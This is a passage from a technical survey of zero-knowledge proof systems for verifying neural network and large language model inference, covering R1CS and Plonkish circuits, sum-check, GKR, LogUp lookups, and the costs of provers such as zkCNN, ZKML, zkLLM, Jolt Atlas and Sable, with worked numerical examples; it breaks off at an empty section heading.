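Softmax combines all of these operations. It turns a list of scores x₁, …, x_n into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each e^(x_i) by the sum of all the exponentials. No short polynomial matches the exponential function well over a wide range. A table of all possible inputs would work for a single number but would be impossibly large for a whole list. Chen and colleagues therefore split the function into steps:

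1. Find the largest score and subtract it from all the others. This does not change the result, but it keeps every exponential between 0 and 1.
2. Look up each exponential in a table.
3. Add the exponentials.
4. Multiply each exponential by the scale factor, then divide it by the sum.

Without the multiplication in step 4, nearly every result would be zero. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and the exponentials are 1 and 0.5, stored as 1,000 and 500. Their sum is 1,500, and the integer part of 1,000/1,500 is 0. Multiplying the numerator by 1,000 before dividing gives 666, which stands for 0.666.

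Language models apply softmax to the attention scores, which determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the tokens before it. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 sets of scores in each of its 12 layers, so a text of 64 tokens has about 300,000 scores. At 100 constraints per division, the softmax divisions alone would take about 30 million constraints.

Language models also normalise the values between layers, dividing them by their standard deviation. For the square root of an integer v, the prover can supply an integer r and show that r² ≤ v < (r + 1)², which takes two range checks, not counting the division. Many image classifiers instead use batch normalisation, which after training multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so a compiler can merge it into the weights of the previous layer.

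### Convolution as polynomial multiplication

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The layer uses each weight many times, so its constraints can far outnumber its parameters. Gold and colleagues built a series of small image classifiers and counted 4.3 million constraints for one with 1.6 million parameters. A deeper one had 406,000 parameters but needed 5.4 million constraints. Each further convolutional layer added 2,320 parameters and 166,208 constraints.

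vCNN, which Seunghwa Lee and colleagues published in 2020, reduced the number of products by treating convolution as multiplication of polynomials. Take the inputs x = (1, 2, 3) and the filter w = (4, 5). Sliding the filter across the inputs, including positions where it overlaps the list only partly, takes six products. The same six products appear in

(1 + 2Z + 3Z²)(4 + 5Z) = 4 + 13Z + 22Z² + 15Z³,

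and the coefficients on the right are the results of the convolution, with the filter in reverse order.

The prover can supply these coefficients and show that the identity holds at enough points. At Z = 10, for example, it becomes 321 · 54 = 17,334. Each point is a constant, so both factors are weighted sums of variables and each check takes one R1CS constraint. Two polynomials of degree 3 that agree at four points are identical, so four constraints replace six. In general, |x| + |w| − 1 constraints replace |x| · |w|, where |x| and |w| are the lengths of the two lists. For 784 inputs and a filter of nine weights, that is 792 constraints instead of 7,056.

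But each of these constraints involves every entry of both lists, so the prover still has to do many additions. vCNN avoids this with a quadratic polynomial program (QPP), a version of the QAP in which each wire carries a polynomial in Z instead of a number, so one gate can multiply two polynomials. ReLU and pooling act on individual numbers and don't benefit from this, so vCNN leaves them in an ordinary QAP and uses commitments to show that both parts of the proof refer to the same values.

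### Packing small numbers

According to Gold and colleagues, ZEN, a compiler from 2021, takes trained PyTorch models, quantises them and proves the result with Groth16. Quantised weights and activations often have only 8 bits, while a field element has about 254, so ZEN packs several of them into one element. This reduces the constraint count and also works for dense layers.

To compute 3 · 4 and 2 · 5 together, for example, store 3 and 2 as 2,003, and 4 and 5 as 5,004. One multiplication gives

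2,003 · 5,004 = 10,023,012.

The last three digits give 3 · 4 = 12, and the first two give 2 · 5 = 10. The 23 in the middle is 3 · 5 + 2 · 4, which the prover ignores. Separating the parts requires range checks, but a long sum of packed products has to be separated only once, at the end, so the checks add few constraints per product.

ZEN also rearranged the quantised arithmetic to avoid negative intermediate values, which would otherwise need sign checks. Together, its techniques reduced the number of constraints by a factor of 5.4 to 22.2. Large networks remained impractical. Feng, Wang and colleagues' *ZENO*, a successor to ZEN, still describes circuits with millions of operations on single numbers as an obstacle.

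### Constraints in a table

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes how developers then moved from Groth16, and from systems that handled only convolutional networks, to halo2, a general-purpose proof library. Its constraint system is of a kind called Plonkish, after PLONK. The toolkit ezkl and the compiler ZKML both use halo2.

A Plonkish system arranges the witness in a table and restricts its cells in three ways:

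- A *custom gate* is a polynomial equation that the cells of a row must satisfy. The developer designs the equation, and selector values switch it on or off for each row.
- A *copy constraint* requires two cells to be equal, which carries a result from one row to another.
- A *lookup* requires certain cells in a row to appear together in a fixed table, such as a list of all pairs (v, ReLU(v)).

Lookups let non-linear functions use far fewer cells. ReLU occupies two, the input and the output, instead of about one per bit. However, the grid must have at least as many rows as the lookup table. A table of all 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows. One for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion, but the public parameters that Chen and colleagues used allow at most 2^28, about 268 million.

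The dense layer from 784 to 128 units takes 100,352 constraints in R1CS, compared with 20,096 rows in a system with 13 columns. One row can hold five inputs, five weights, a running total and the new total, with one cell left over, so each output takes 157 rows. The 128 ReLUs fit in 22 rows, compared with 4,352 R1CS constraints, although the lookup table and the rescaling add to this. A row takes more work than an R1CS constraint because the prover has to commit to every column.

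When the weights are public, R1CS has an advantage over a Plonkish table because a sum of any length adds no constraints. In a Plonkish table, even a sum with constant coefficients uses cells. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs, *Bionetta* estimates about 200,000 halo2 gates, compared with 3,700 constraints in its own system. But the estimate assumes one gate per product, and with five products per row the layer would take 40,000 rows.

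Plonkish systems can also let the prover commit to part of the witness before it receives a random challenge. Chen and colleagues use this to verify matrix products with Freivalds's check, which saves work when a layer processes many inputs at once. Lookups also require such a challenge, which standard Groth16 doesn't support. *Bionetta* adds this step to Groth16, but the verifier must compute one more pairing. With lookups, the layer that took 8.36 million constraints takes about 420,000.

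### Laying out the table

The number of rows must be a power of two, so exceeding one by a single row nearly doubles the proving time. The best way to write an operation therefore depends on the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues describe a table with 10 columns and 2^20 rows, of which only 100 are free. For a single 16-bit ReLU, the best method is to build the bit decomposition from gates that the circuit already has. This takes 32 of the free rows, while a lookup would add three columns to the whole table. For 2^18 ReLUs, the same method would fill 2^23 rows, so a lookup may be better.

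ZKML's optimiser simulates many layouts, estimates the proving time of each and picks the fastest. For a recommendation model with 764,000 parameters, proving took 34 seconds with the chosen layout and 860 seconds when Chen and colleagues allowed only one way of writing each layer.

Their largest model was a distilled version of GPT-2, a smaller network that imitates the original, with 81.3 million parameters. The optimiser gave it 13 columns and 2^25 rows, about 436 million cells. Proving took 3,652 seconds, just over an hour, on a cloud server with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. The proof was 28 kilobytes long and took 18.7 seconds to check. Chen and colleagues put the model at 188.9 million arithmetic operations, slightly more than two per parameter. A model of this kind needs about that many to process one token, so the proof seems to cover little more than a single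 token. Newer systems are much faster. *zkComposer* reports that zkGPT, which uses sum-check, took 148 seconds to prove a GPT-2 computation on 64 tokens with 192 processor cores. Running the model without a proof on the same machine took 0.09 seconds.

Changing the network can also reduce the prover's work. *TeleSparse* (2025) sets many weights to zero and narrows the range of inputs to the activation functions, which shrinks the lookup tables. With halo2, this reduced the prover's memory use by 67% and its time by 46%, with an accuracy loss of about 1%.

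### Comparing the proof systems

In *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), the start-up Modulus Labs made an early attempt to compare proof systems on the same networks. The team tested Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN on multi-layer perceptrons (networks made of dense layers) of increasing size and depth, and measured how each system's proving time and memory grew. They compared the results with what commercial products would need, and argued on that basis for a prover built specifically for machine learning.

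Chen and colleagues give figures for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.2 million parameters:

| System | Method | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vCNN | QPP and QAP | 31 hours (estimate) | 20 s | 0.34 kB |
| ZKML | Plonkish | 584 s | 16 ms | 12.1 kB |
| zkCNN | Sum-check | 88 s | 59 ms | 341 kB |

The estimate for vCNN comes from zkCNN's developers, who had an interest in the comparison. Chen and colleagues report that ZKML proves faster than zkCNN at the same accuracy, but they used a different network for ZKML, ResNet-18, which took 53 seconds to prove. On VGG-16, zkCNN was more than six times as fast as ZKML, although its proof was 28 times as long.

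### Removing redundant checks

Compilers assemble circuits from ready-made components, each with all the range checks it might need on its own. When two components are connected, one may check a value that the other already restricts. For example, a ReLU component may check that its output lies in a certain range, but if the next layer checks that the same value lies in a narrower range, the first check is unnecessary.

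Deleting such checks is risky, because a missing constraint can let a prover forge results. Suppose that x + y = 10 and that two checks require x and y to lie between 0 and 10. Each check follows from the equation and the other check, so either one can be deleted, but deleting both would let a prover use x = −5 and y = 15.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids this mistake. The tool works out the possible range and any known bits of every variable, and records which constraints establish each fact. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, without circular reasoning. For each circuit, a proof assistant (a program that verifies mathematical proofs) then confirms that the original and reduced circuits accept the same witnesses. On a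 circuit with 116 constraints, the tool found the redundant checks in 0.06 seconds, while an exact solver took 11.4 hours to find the same ones.

Xue and colleagues tested the tool on seven networks, six of them with both ezkl and ZKML. On average, it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. It shrank ZKML's circuits by 22% to 49% but ezkl's by only 3% to 25%, because ezkl already shares range checks between components. Existing optimisers, which look for duplicate or inactive constraints, removed at most 0.4% of constraints in a separate test.

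The number of constraints removed was a poor guide to the time saved. In ezkl's circuit for BERT-tiny, a small language model, removing 24.9% of the constraints cut the proving time by 72.8%, from 4,783 seconds to about 1,300. For a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, removing 12.1% cut it by only 1.1%. A halo2 prover commits to whole columns, so deleting a check saves little unless it also eliminates an entire column or lookup. The slowest circuit in the test, another recurrent network compiled with ezkl, went from 7.6 hours of processor time to about six.

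## Sum-check and table lookups in place of large constraint systems

Removing redundant checks shrinks a circuit, but multiplying two secret n × n matrices still takes n³ constraints in R1CS, or about 69 billion for n = 4,096. Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. According to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models exploit this by using the sum-check protocol for matrix products, and they use table lookups for non-linear functions.

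### From a random vector to a random point

Take this product as an example:

```
    A = 1 2      B = 5 6      C = AB = 19 22
        3 4          7 8               43 50
```

Freivalds's check multiplies both sides by a random vector, such as v = (1, 10). This gives Cv = (239, 543) and Bv = (65, 87). Since A(65, 87) is also (239, 543), the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the second entry of Cv would be 553 instead of 543. These equations hold for ordinary integers, so they also hold modulo 97 or any other prime.

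When one matrix product feeds into the next, as in a neural network, Freivalds's check requires the prover to send every intermediate result. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, considers squaring an n × n matrix k times in a row. Freivalds's check requires all k results, which is kn² numbers, while sum-check requires only the last matrix and a number of further values proportional to k·log n.

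Sum-check works on polynomials, so the matrices have to become polynomials first. A 2 × 2 matrix assigns a number to each pair of indices, and each index is 0 or 1. Its *multilinear extension* is the only polynomial that gives the same numbers at those pairs and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For C it is

C̃(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

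In the same way, Ã(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k and B̃(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y. Larger matrices use one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has an extension in 24 variables. In general, the extension of a list f with 2^v entries is

f̃(r) = Σ_b f(b) · eq(r, b), where eq(r, b) = Π_j (r_j b_j + (1 − r_j)(1 − b_j)).

The sum runs over all strings b of v bits. When r is a string of bits, eq(r, b) is 1 for b = r and 0 otherwise.

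The rule for multiplying matrices carries over to the extensions:

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)B̃(1, y).

Both sides have degree at most 1 in x and in y and agree when x and y are 0 or 1, so they agree everywhere. The verifier can therefore test the whole matrix at one random point, such as x = 2 and y = 3, where C̃(2, 3) = 100 and the right side is 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100. With the false entry 51, the left side would be 106. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this test misses an error with probability at most 2·log₂ n/|F|, which is 2/97 here.

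### The protocol round by round

The verifier still has to check the sum on the right, which has n terms for an n × n product. Sum-check, which researchers used around 1990 to prove IP = PSPACE, checks it with a few messages. Suppose the prover claims a polynomial g(x₁, …, x_v) adds up to H over all 2^v ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should equal the sum of g with x₁ = X and the other variables still running over 0 and 1.
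2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and that the degree of g₁ is not too high. It then sends a random number r₁.
3. The new claim is that g₁(r₁) equals the sum with x₁ fixed at r₁. The two parties repeat the first two steps for x₂, and so on.
4. After v rounds, the only remaining claim is the value of g at the point (r₁, …, r_v), which the verifier checks directly.

The 2 × 2 product has a single summation variable, k, so it takes one round. The prover sends

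g₁(k) = Ã(2, k)B̃(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then draws k = 4 and confirms that g₁(4) and Ã(2, 4) · B̃(4, 3) = 9 · 16 both equal 144. A prover that had claimed 51 would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. That polynomial differs from the true one, and two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points, so the false claim would pass this check for at most two of the 97 possible values of k.

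A longer sum shows why the prover's work stays small. Suppose the prover claims that the dot product of the lists a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (2, 1, 1, 3) is 2 + 2 + 3 + 12 = 19.

- *Round 1.* The prover leaves the last bit of the index free, which joins neighbouring entries into lines. The list a becomes (1 + X, 3 + X), and b becomes (2 − X, 1 + 2X). The prover sends g₁(X) = (1 + X)(2 − X) + (3 + X)(1 + 2X) = 5 + 8X + X², and the verifier checks that 5 + 14 = 19. If the verifier draws 5, the new claim is g₁(5) = 70.
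- *Round 2.* The prover sets X = 5, which shortens the lists to (6, 8) and (−3, 11). Their dot product is indeed 70. The prover sends g₂(X) = (6 + 2X)(−3 + 14X), and the verifier checks that −18 + 88 = 70. If the verifier draws 2, the lists shrink to the single numbers 10 and 25, and g₂(2) = 250 is their product.

The lists halve in every round, so all the rounds together take about twice as much work as the first. For an n × n product, most of the prover's additional work is evaluating the matrices at the random x and y, which takes on the order of n² operations. The prover can use any algorithm to compute the product. In Thaler's tests with 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 73.65 seconds in the finite field and the proof added 0.13 seconds. The verifier took 2.89 seconds, mostly to read the matrices.

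If the polynomial has degree at most d in each variable, a false claim survives v rounds with probability at most vd/|F|, because in each round at most d of the possible challenges can make it true. For n = 4,096, the 12 rounds of degree 2 contribute 24/|F|, and the initial random point contributes another 24/|F|. The total is about 2^−248 in a 254-bit field. In a 31-bit field it would be about one in 45 million, so practical systems draw the challenges from a larger extension field, as Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) note in *zkDuel*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which produces proofs for language models, draws its sum-check challenges from an extension field with about 2^124 elements, which lowers the total to about 2^−118.

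In the last step, the verifier needs the values of Ã and B̃ at a random point. *SafetyNets* (2017), an early use of sum-check on neural networks, has the verifier compute the weight matrix's value on its own, in time proportional to the number of weights. A company with secret weights instead commits to their multilinear extension and opens the commitment at that point.

### R1CS without a QAP

Sum-check can also prove an ordinary R1CS. Setty, in *Spartan*, does this without interpolating the constraints into a QAP or computing a quotient H. For each constraint i, define the error

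E_i = (Az)_i · (Bz)_i − (Cz)_i.

The witness is valid if every error is zero. A sum-check proof that the errors add up to zero is not enough, because nonzero errors can cancel. In the two-input neuron from the earlier sections, the weights (1, 2) and inputs (3, 1) give m₁ = 3, m₂ = 2 and y = 25. Suppose the company uses m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 2 and claims that y = 35. The three errors are then 3 − 4 = −1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 36 − 35 = 1, which add up to zero.

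The verifier prevents this by drawing a random point τ and multiplying each error by eq(τ, i), with i written in binary. For τ = (2, 3), the first three weights are 2, −3 and −4, and the weighted sum is −2 + 0 − 4 = −6. This is not zero, so the verifier detects the false claim. If any error is non-zero, the weighted sum is zero with probability at most (log₂ m)/|F|, where m is the number of constraints.

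A first sum-check reduces the weighted sum to claims about Az, Bz and Cz at one random point. Each of these values is itself a sum over the entries of z, so a second sum-check proves a random combination of all three. The verifier then needs one value of the extension of z, which comes from a commitment to the witness, and one value from each of the three public matrices. The verifier can commit to those matrices once, in advance, and let the prover open the commitments. This preparation involves no secret numbers, so it does not need a trusted setup.

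The prover's sum-check work grows linearly with the number of non-zero matrix entries, whereas computing H takes O(n log n) operations. On circuits with up to about a million constraints, Setty found Spartan's prover twice as fast as the leading system with a trusted setup, and 16 times as fast on circuits that repeat the same computation many times.

The same R1CS can therefore be used with Groth16 or Spartan, and Spartan works with several commitment schemes. But changing the proof method alone does not help with large matrix products, because the R1CS for multiplying two n × n matrices would still have n³ constraints. Provers for neural networks avoid these constraints by applying sum-check to the matrices directly.

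### GKR: from the output back to the input

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to chain sum-checks through a whole circuit. Their protocol, GKR, needs a layered circuit with wires only between neighbouring layers. The prover sends the output, and the verifier evaluates its multilinear extension at a random point. A sum-check reduces the claim about this value to a claim about the previous layer. Repeating this step layer by layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier can check. The prover never sends the values of the intermediate layers.

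Each step uses an equation that expresses the value V(p) of a gate p through the values U of the previous layer:

V(p) = Σ_(q,s) [add(p, q, s) · (U(q) + U(s)) + mult(p, q, s) · U(q) · U(s)].

Here add(p, q, s) is 1 if gate p adds the outputs of gates q and s, and 0 otherwise, and mult is defined the same way for multiplication. The sum-check leaves two claims about the previous layer, at different points, because a gate has two inputs. To merge them, the prover sends the polynomial that gives the values of Ũ along the line through both points. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches the claims at those points and continues with a random point on the line.

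A straightforward implementation takes the prover on the order of S³ steps for a circuit with S gates. Later work reduced this to S·log S, and Thaler then reduced it to S for circuits with regular wiring. This prover was less than ten times slower than a program that only evaluated the circuit. Proving a 512 × 512 matrix product layer by layer still took 38 seconds, because the circuit has a gate for every multiplication. Handling all the layers of additions in a single sum-check reduced this to 23 seconds.

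A neural network is a sequence of layers, so the prover can apply the matrix version of sum-check to each dense layer, working from output to input as in GKR. Suppose the last layer computes y = Wa from weights W and activations a. Sum-check reduces a claim about ỹ at a random point to one claim about W̃ and another about ã. The verifier checks the claim about W̃ against the commitment to the weights, and the claim about ã passes to the previous layer. This also reduces the amount of data the prover must commit to. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, divides a prover's work into committing to data and proving that the data is well-formed, and argues that the fastest systems use sum-check to reduce both.

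Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, extended this approach to convolutions. As in vCNN, a convolution becomes a multiplication of polynomials, but here the prover shows that it transformed both lists with the FFT, multiplied the results entry by entry and transformed the product back. An FFT of length N multiplies a list by the matrix with entries ω^(jk), where ω is an N-th root of unity. A sum-check for that product needs the matrix's extension at a random r for every column k. Computed directly, this would take N² steps, but the powers of ω factor according to the binary digits of j:

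F(r, k) = Π_i ((1 − r_i) + r_i · ω^(2^i · k)).

The factor for digit i takes only N/2^i different values, so the prover can build the table in about 2N steps. For large N, proving the FFT therefore takes fewer operations than computing it, which takes on the order of N·log N.

zkCNN can prove single predictions and also the accuracy of a secret model on a public dataset, which Liu and colleagues demonstrated with VGG-16 on 20 images.

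### Lookups as sums of fractions

ReLU, softmax and rounding interrupt the chain of sum-checks because they are not low-degree polynomials. The prover can commit to the bits of every value, as in R1CS, or show that each input-output pair appears in a table. Many recent systems do the table lookup with LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022.

Take a ReLU table for the inputs from −2 to 2. The verifier draws a random β, and both parties combine each pair (v, ReLU(v)) into the single number v + β·ReLU(v). With β = 10:

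| Input | Output | Combined number | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 1 |

Suppose the network applies ReLU to −1, 2, −1 and 1, which gives the combined numbers −1, 22, −1 and 11. The prover commits to these lookups and to the last column of the table, and then shows that

1/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 11) = 2/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 22).

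The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the network used that entry. The verifier tests the identity at a random Z. For Z = 23, both sides equal 7/6.

If the prover claims that ReLU(−1) = 1, the combined number is 9, and the left side contains 1/(Z − 9). This fraction grows without limit as Z approaches 9. No fraction on the right does, because 9 is not in the table, so no choice of counts can make the two sides identical. The prover has to fix its values before it learns β, since it could otherwise choose a false pair that combines to the same number as a genuine one. With β = 1, for example, the false pair (−1, 1) and the genuine pair (0, 0) both become 0. It also has to fix the counts before it learns Z, since it could otherwise choose fractional counts that make the sums match at that point.

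To prove a long sum of fractions, the prover adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and continues until one fraction remains. The rule is

n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁).

At Z = 23, the four lookups contribute the fractions 1/24, 1/1, 1/24 and 1/12. The first pair sums to 25/24 and the second to 36/288, for a total of 8,064/6,912, or 7/6. Computing the numerators and denominators takes only additions and multiplications, so this tree is a layered circuit, and the prover can use GKR to prove the result without committing to the intermediate fractions.

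LogUp can fail in small fields because, modulo a prime p, a false value *a* used exactly p times contributes p/(Z − a) = 0 to the sum and goes undetected. Modulo 97, a prover could hide 97 copies of the same wrong ReLU result. With a 31-bit prime, this takes about two billion copies, but Solberg counts around 700 billion lookups for a 32-billion-parameter language model processing 16,384 tokens. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, each with its own counts.

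### Splitting a table that is too large

For softmax, Solberg uses a table of exponentials with 2^23 (about 8.4 million) inputs and rounds each result to a multiple of 1/1,024. A single table soon becomes impossible as inputs get wider. For example, an operation on two 64-bit numbers would need 2^128 rows.

Many functions can be assembled from smaller tables. Benno and colleagues show this for ReLU by cutting a number into a high half and a low half. An 8-bit example in two's complement, the usual way for computers to store signed integers, needs three tables with 16 entries each:

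- P(high) is 16 times the high half if the sign bit is 0, and 0 otherwise.
- N(high) is 1 if the sign bit is 0, and 0 otherwise.
- S(low) is the low half itself.

Then ReLU = P(high) + N(high) · S(low). The number 60 is 0011 1100 in binary, so its halves are 3 and 12, and the formula gives 48 + 1 · 12 = 60. The number −60 is 1100 0100, and its sign bit makes both P and N zero. For 32-bit numbers, each table has 65,536 entries. The exponential also splits, because e^(−(256h + l)) = e^(−256h) · e^(−l). However, multiplying two rounded values adds a small error.

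### Jolt Atlas

Jolt Atlas, by Benno and colleagues, uses lookups as much as possible. It adapts Jolt, a prover for ordinary processor programs, to models stored in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. It follows the model's operations on whole tensors (multi-dimensional arrays of numbers) instead of simulating a processor.

Its lookup argument uses lists instead of fractions. The prover represents each lookup as a list with a 1 at the table position it reads and 0 everywhere else. The result is the dot product of this list with the table. For example, the lookup of ReLU(2) in the table above is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) · (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) = 2. One sum-check proves the dot products, and others prove that each list contains only zeros and ones and adds up to 1. A list for a 64-bit position would have 2^64 entries, so the prover cuts the position into short pieces and uses a short list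 for each.

The whole proof is a network of sum-checks, in which the value left over from one becomes the claim that another proves. The prover can combine sum-checks that do not depend on each other, which leaves fewer claims to handle separately.

Functions such as tanh and erf are harder to split, so Jolt Atlas shrinks their tables by changing the model. It divides every input to such a function by 4, which keeps the table to 65,536 entries. Benno and colleagues argue that this makes no difference for most inputs, because they are so large that the function is already close to 1 or −1. This holds only for inputs that are still large after the division. For example, tanh(3) is 0.995, but dividing the input by 4 gives tanh(0.75), which is 0.635. Benno and colleagues report output differences of up to 55 on a scale where 128 stands for 1, and consider this acceptable for most tasks. That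 is over 40% of the function's maximum value, so a user would need separate evidence that the altered model still performs well.

For nanoGPT, a language model with about 250,000 parameters, Jolt Atlas took 14 seconds to generate a proof on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds in ezkl's own published benchmark.

### Hiding the sum-check messages

Sum-check on its own is not zero-knowledge. In the 2 × 2 example, the message 40 + 18k + 2k² depends on the matrices, and a user who collected enough such messages could work out secret weights. In Jolt Atlas, the prover therefore sends Pedersen commitments in place of the coefficients, then proves that the hidden coefficients would pass the verifier's checks.

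Those checks are proved with a very small R1CS. A round of degree d takes d + 1 constraints, so the 12 degree-2 rounds for a 4,096 × 4,096 product take 36, plus a few that connect them to the rest of the proof. To hide the small witness w, the prover adds r·w′, a random multiple of a random witness w′, and shows that the sum w + r·w′ satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the constraints.

### Longer proofs and slower checks

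These methods produce longer proofs than Groth16, and the proofs take longer to check. A Groth16 proof is 128 bytes long and takes less than a millisecond to check, whatever the size of the circuit. A sum-check proof needs at least one message per round, so its length grows at least with the logarithm of the computation's size (ZKProof, 2020). The 36 coefficients for one large matrix product take 1,152 bytes in a 254-bit field, and a network has many layers. Each proof also has to open the commitments to the weights. zkCNN's proof for VGG-16 is more than 2,600 times as long as a Groth16 proof, and Jolt Atlas takes about half a second to check its nanoGPT proof.

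*Sable* is an extreme case. Its proofs for language models with 30 to 33 billion parameters are between 106 and 477 mebibytes long, and checking one takes between 19 and 56 seconds on a single processor core. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge. An auditor could accept such a proof for an open model, but most users could not handle one for every answer. Recursion is a possible remedy. The prover would run the verifier's checks inside a second proof system and send only the second, shorter proof. For a 4,096-token *Sable* proof, this would require proving 4.2 million steps of a hash function, and Solberg has so far built only the first components.

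## Proving the output of large language models: systems and costs

In 2024, a prover built on sum-checks and table lookups took about 13 minutes to prove a computation by a language model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released a prover that handles a 400-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

### One request through the prover

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 900 tokens and the model answers with 100. The company can prove the answer in five steps:

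1. *Commit to the weights.* The company encodes the quantised weights as polynomials and publishes a commitment. It does this once per model, before it serves any requests.
2. *Run the model.* The prover feeds the prompt and answer through the integer version of the model. It records the matrix products, rounding remainders and table lookups in a list called the trace.
3. *Commit to the trace.* The prover commits to the values that the later steps cannot derive from others, such as the remainders. It hashes these commitments to obtain random challenges.
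4. *Prove the layers.* Starting from the output, the prover uses sum-checks to reduce claims about each layer to claims about the layer before it.
5. *Open the weights.* Each weight matrix leaves a claim about its value at one random point. The prover opens the commitment from step 1 to confirm these values.

Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers with seven large weight matrices each, so step 5 involves checking at least 280 claims. Provers usually combine such claims using random coefficients, so they need far fewer openings.

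The model's last layer gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the prover has to show that no other score is higher, which takes one comparison per vocabulary entry. Many services instead pick tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The statement then also has to fix the random numbers, or the company could keep drawing until it got an answer it liked.

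### Attention and softmax

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The attention score of token i for token j is the dot product of query i and key j, so the matrix product QKᵀ contains all the scores. The model then applies softmax to the scores and multiplies the resulting matrix by the matrix of value vectors.

In a dense layer, one of the two factors is a weight matrix that the company has already committed to. But both factors of the attention product QKᵀ are intermediate values, so the sum-check for this product leaves one claim about Q and one about K. Further sum-checks on the products that created Q and K turn these into claims about weight matrices and the previous layer's activations.

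zkLLM, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the divisions in softmax with a method called zkAttn. Dividing e^x by the sum of all the exponentials in a row gives the same result as computing e^(x − s), where s is the logarithm of that sum. The prover supplies s, and the verifier only has to check that the results in the row add up to 1.

For the scores (2, 1, 0), the correct shift is s = 2.408, and the results are

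e^(−0.408) = 0.665, e^(−1.408) = 0.245 and e^(−2.408) = 0.090,

which add up to 1.000. A prover that used s = 2 would get 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and the total of 1.503 would give it away. Rounding means that honest totals can differ slightly from 1, so the check has to allow a small tolerance. If the total may be off by half a percent, a dishonest prover can change every weight in the row by about half a percent, but it cannot change their proportions.

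The exponentials come from split tables, here with one table for each digit of the exponent, for example

e^(−1.408) = e^(−1) · e^(−0.4) · e^(−0.008) = 0.368 · 0.670 · 0.992 = 0.245.

When x is very large, e^(−x) does not have to be calculated exactly. To three decimal places, e^(−10) rounds to zero, so e^(−x) is also zero for any x with a non-zero tens digit.

For lookups, Sun and colleagues built tlookup, which is related to LogUp and handles a whole tensor at once. The prover commits to the fractions on both sides of the LogUp identity, and a sum-check shows that the fractions are correct and that the two sums agree. The prover applies the same few operations to every entry, which suits a GPU. Some older lookup arguments require the prover to sort the values first, which is harder to do in parallel.

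### One proof for the whole answer

A model generates its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the earlier ones. The prover starts with the complete text, so it can process all the positions together, as a model does when it processes a prompt (the *prefill* stage). Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so in exact arithmetic this single pass gives the same scores at each position as the model computed when it chose the next token.

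One proof for all the tokens takes much less work than a separate proof for each. If opening the weights takes 50 seconds and proving the work on each token takes 0.01 seconds, separate proofs for 100 tokens would take 100 · 50.01 = 5,001 seconds, while a single proof would take 51 seconds. Separate proofs would also have to pass the keys and values of all earlier tokens from one proof to the next, with commitments to show that the company had not changed them.

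Many earlier systems proved only a single pass through the model, which covers one new token. DeepProve and zkAgent instead prove all the tokens that the model generates for a prompt.

### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues measured six provers in November 2026 and found the same split in proving time. Opening the weight commitments takes almost the same time for any input length, because the number of weights is fixed, while the work on intermediate values grows with each token. Short requests therefore take more proving time per token, since the time for the openings is spread over fewer tokens.

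As inputs get longer, provers run out of memory before running time becomes the main obstacle. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 40 sets of attention scores in each of its 40 layers. For 2,048 tokens, the full score matrices contain 1,600 · 2,048² = 6.7 billion numbers, about half as many as the model has weights, and for 4,096 tokens they contain 27 billion, about twice as many as it has weights. At 32 bytes per field element, the scores for 2,048 tokens would fill 215 gigabytes. A 31-bit field reduces this to 27 gigabytes, but the prover also needs space for the other intermediate values and the weights.

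The order of the work adds to the memory problem. The model computes from input to output, but the proof proceeds from output to input, so the prover needs the first layer's values last. It can store them until then or recompute them, which saves memory but takes longer. Working on one layer at a time also reduces memory use, since the attention scores of one Llama 2 layer take up only 5.4 gigabytes.

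### Comparing the systems

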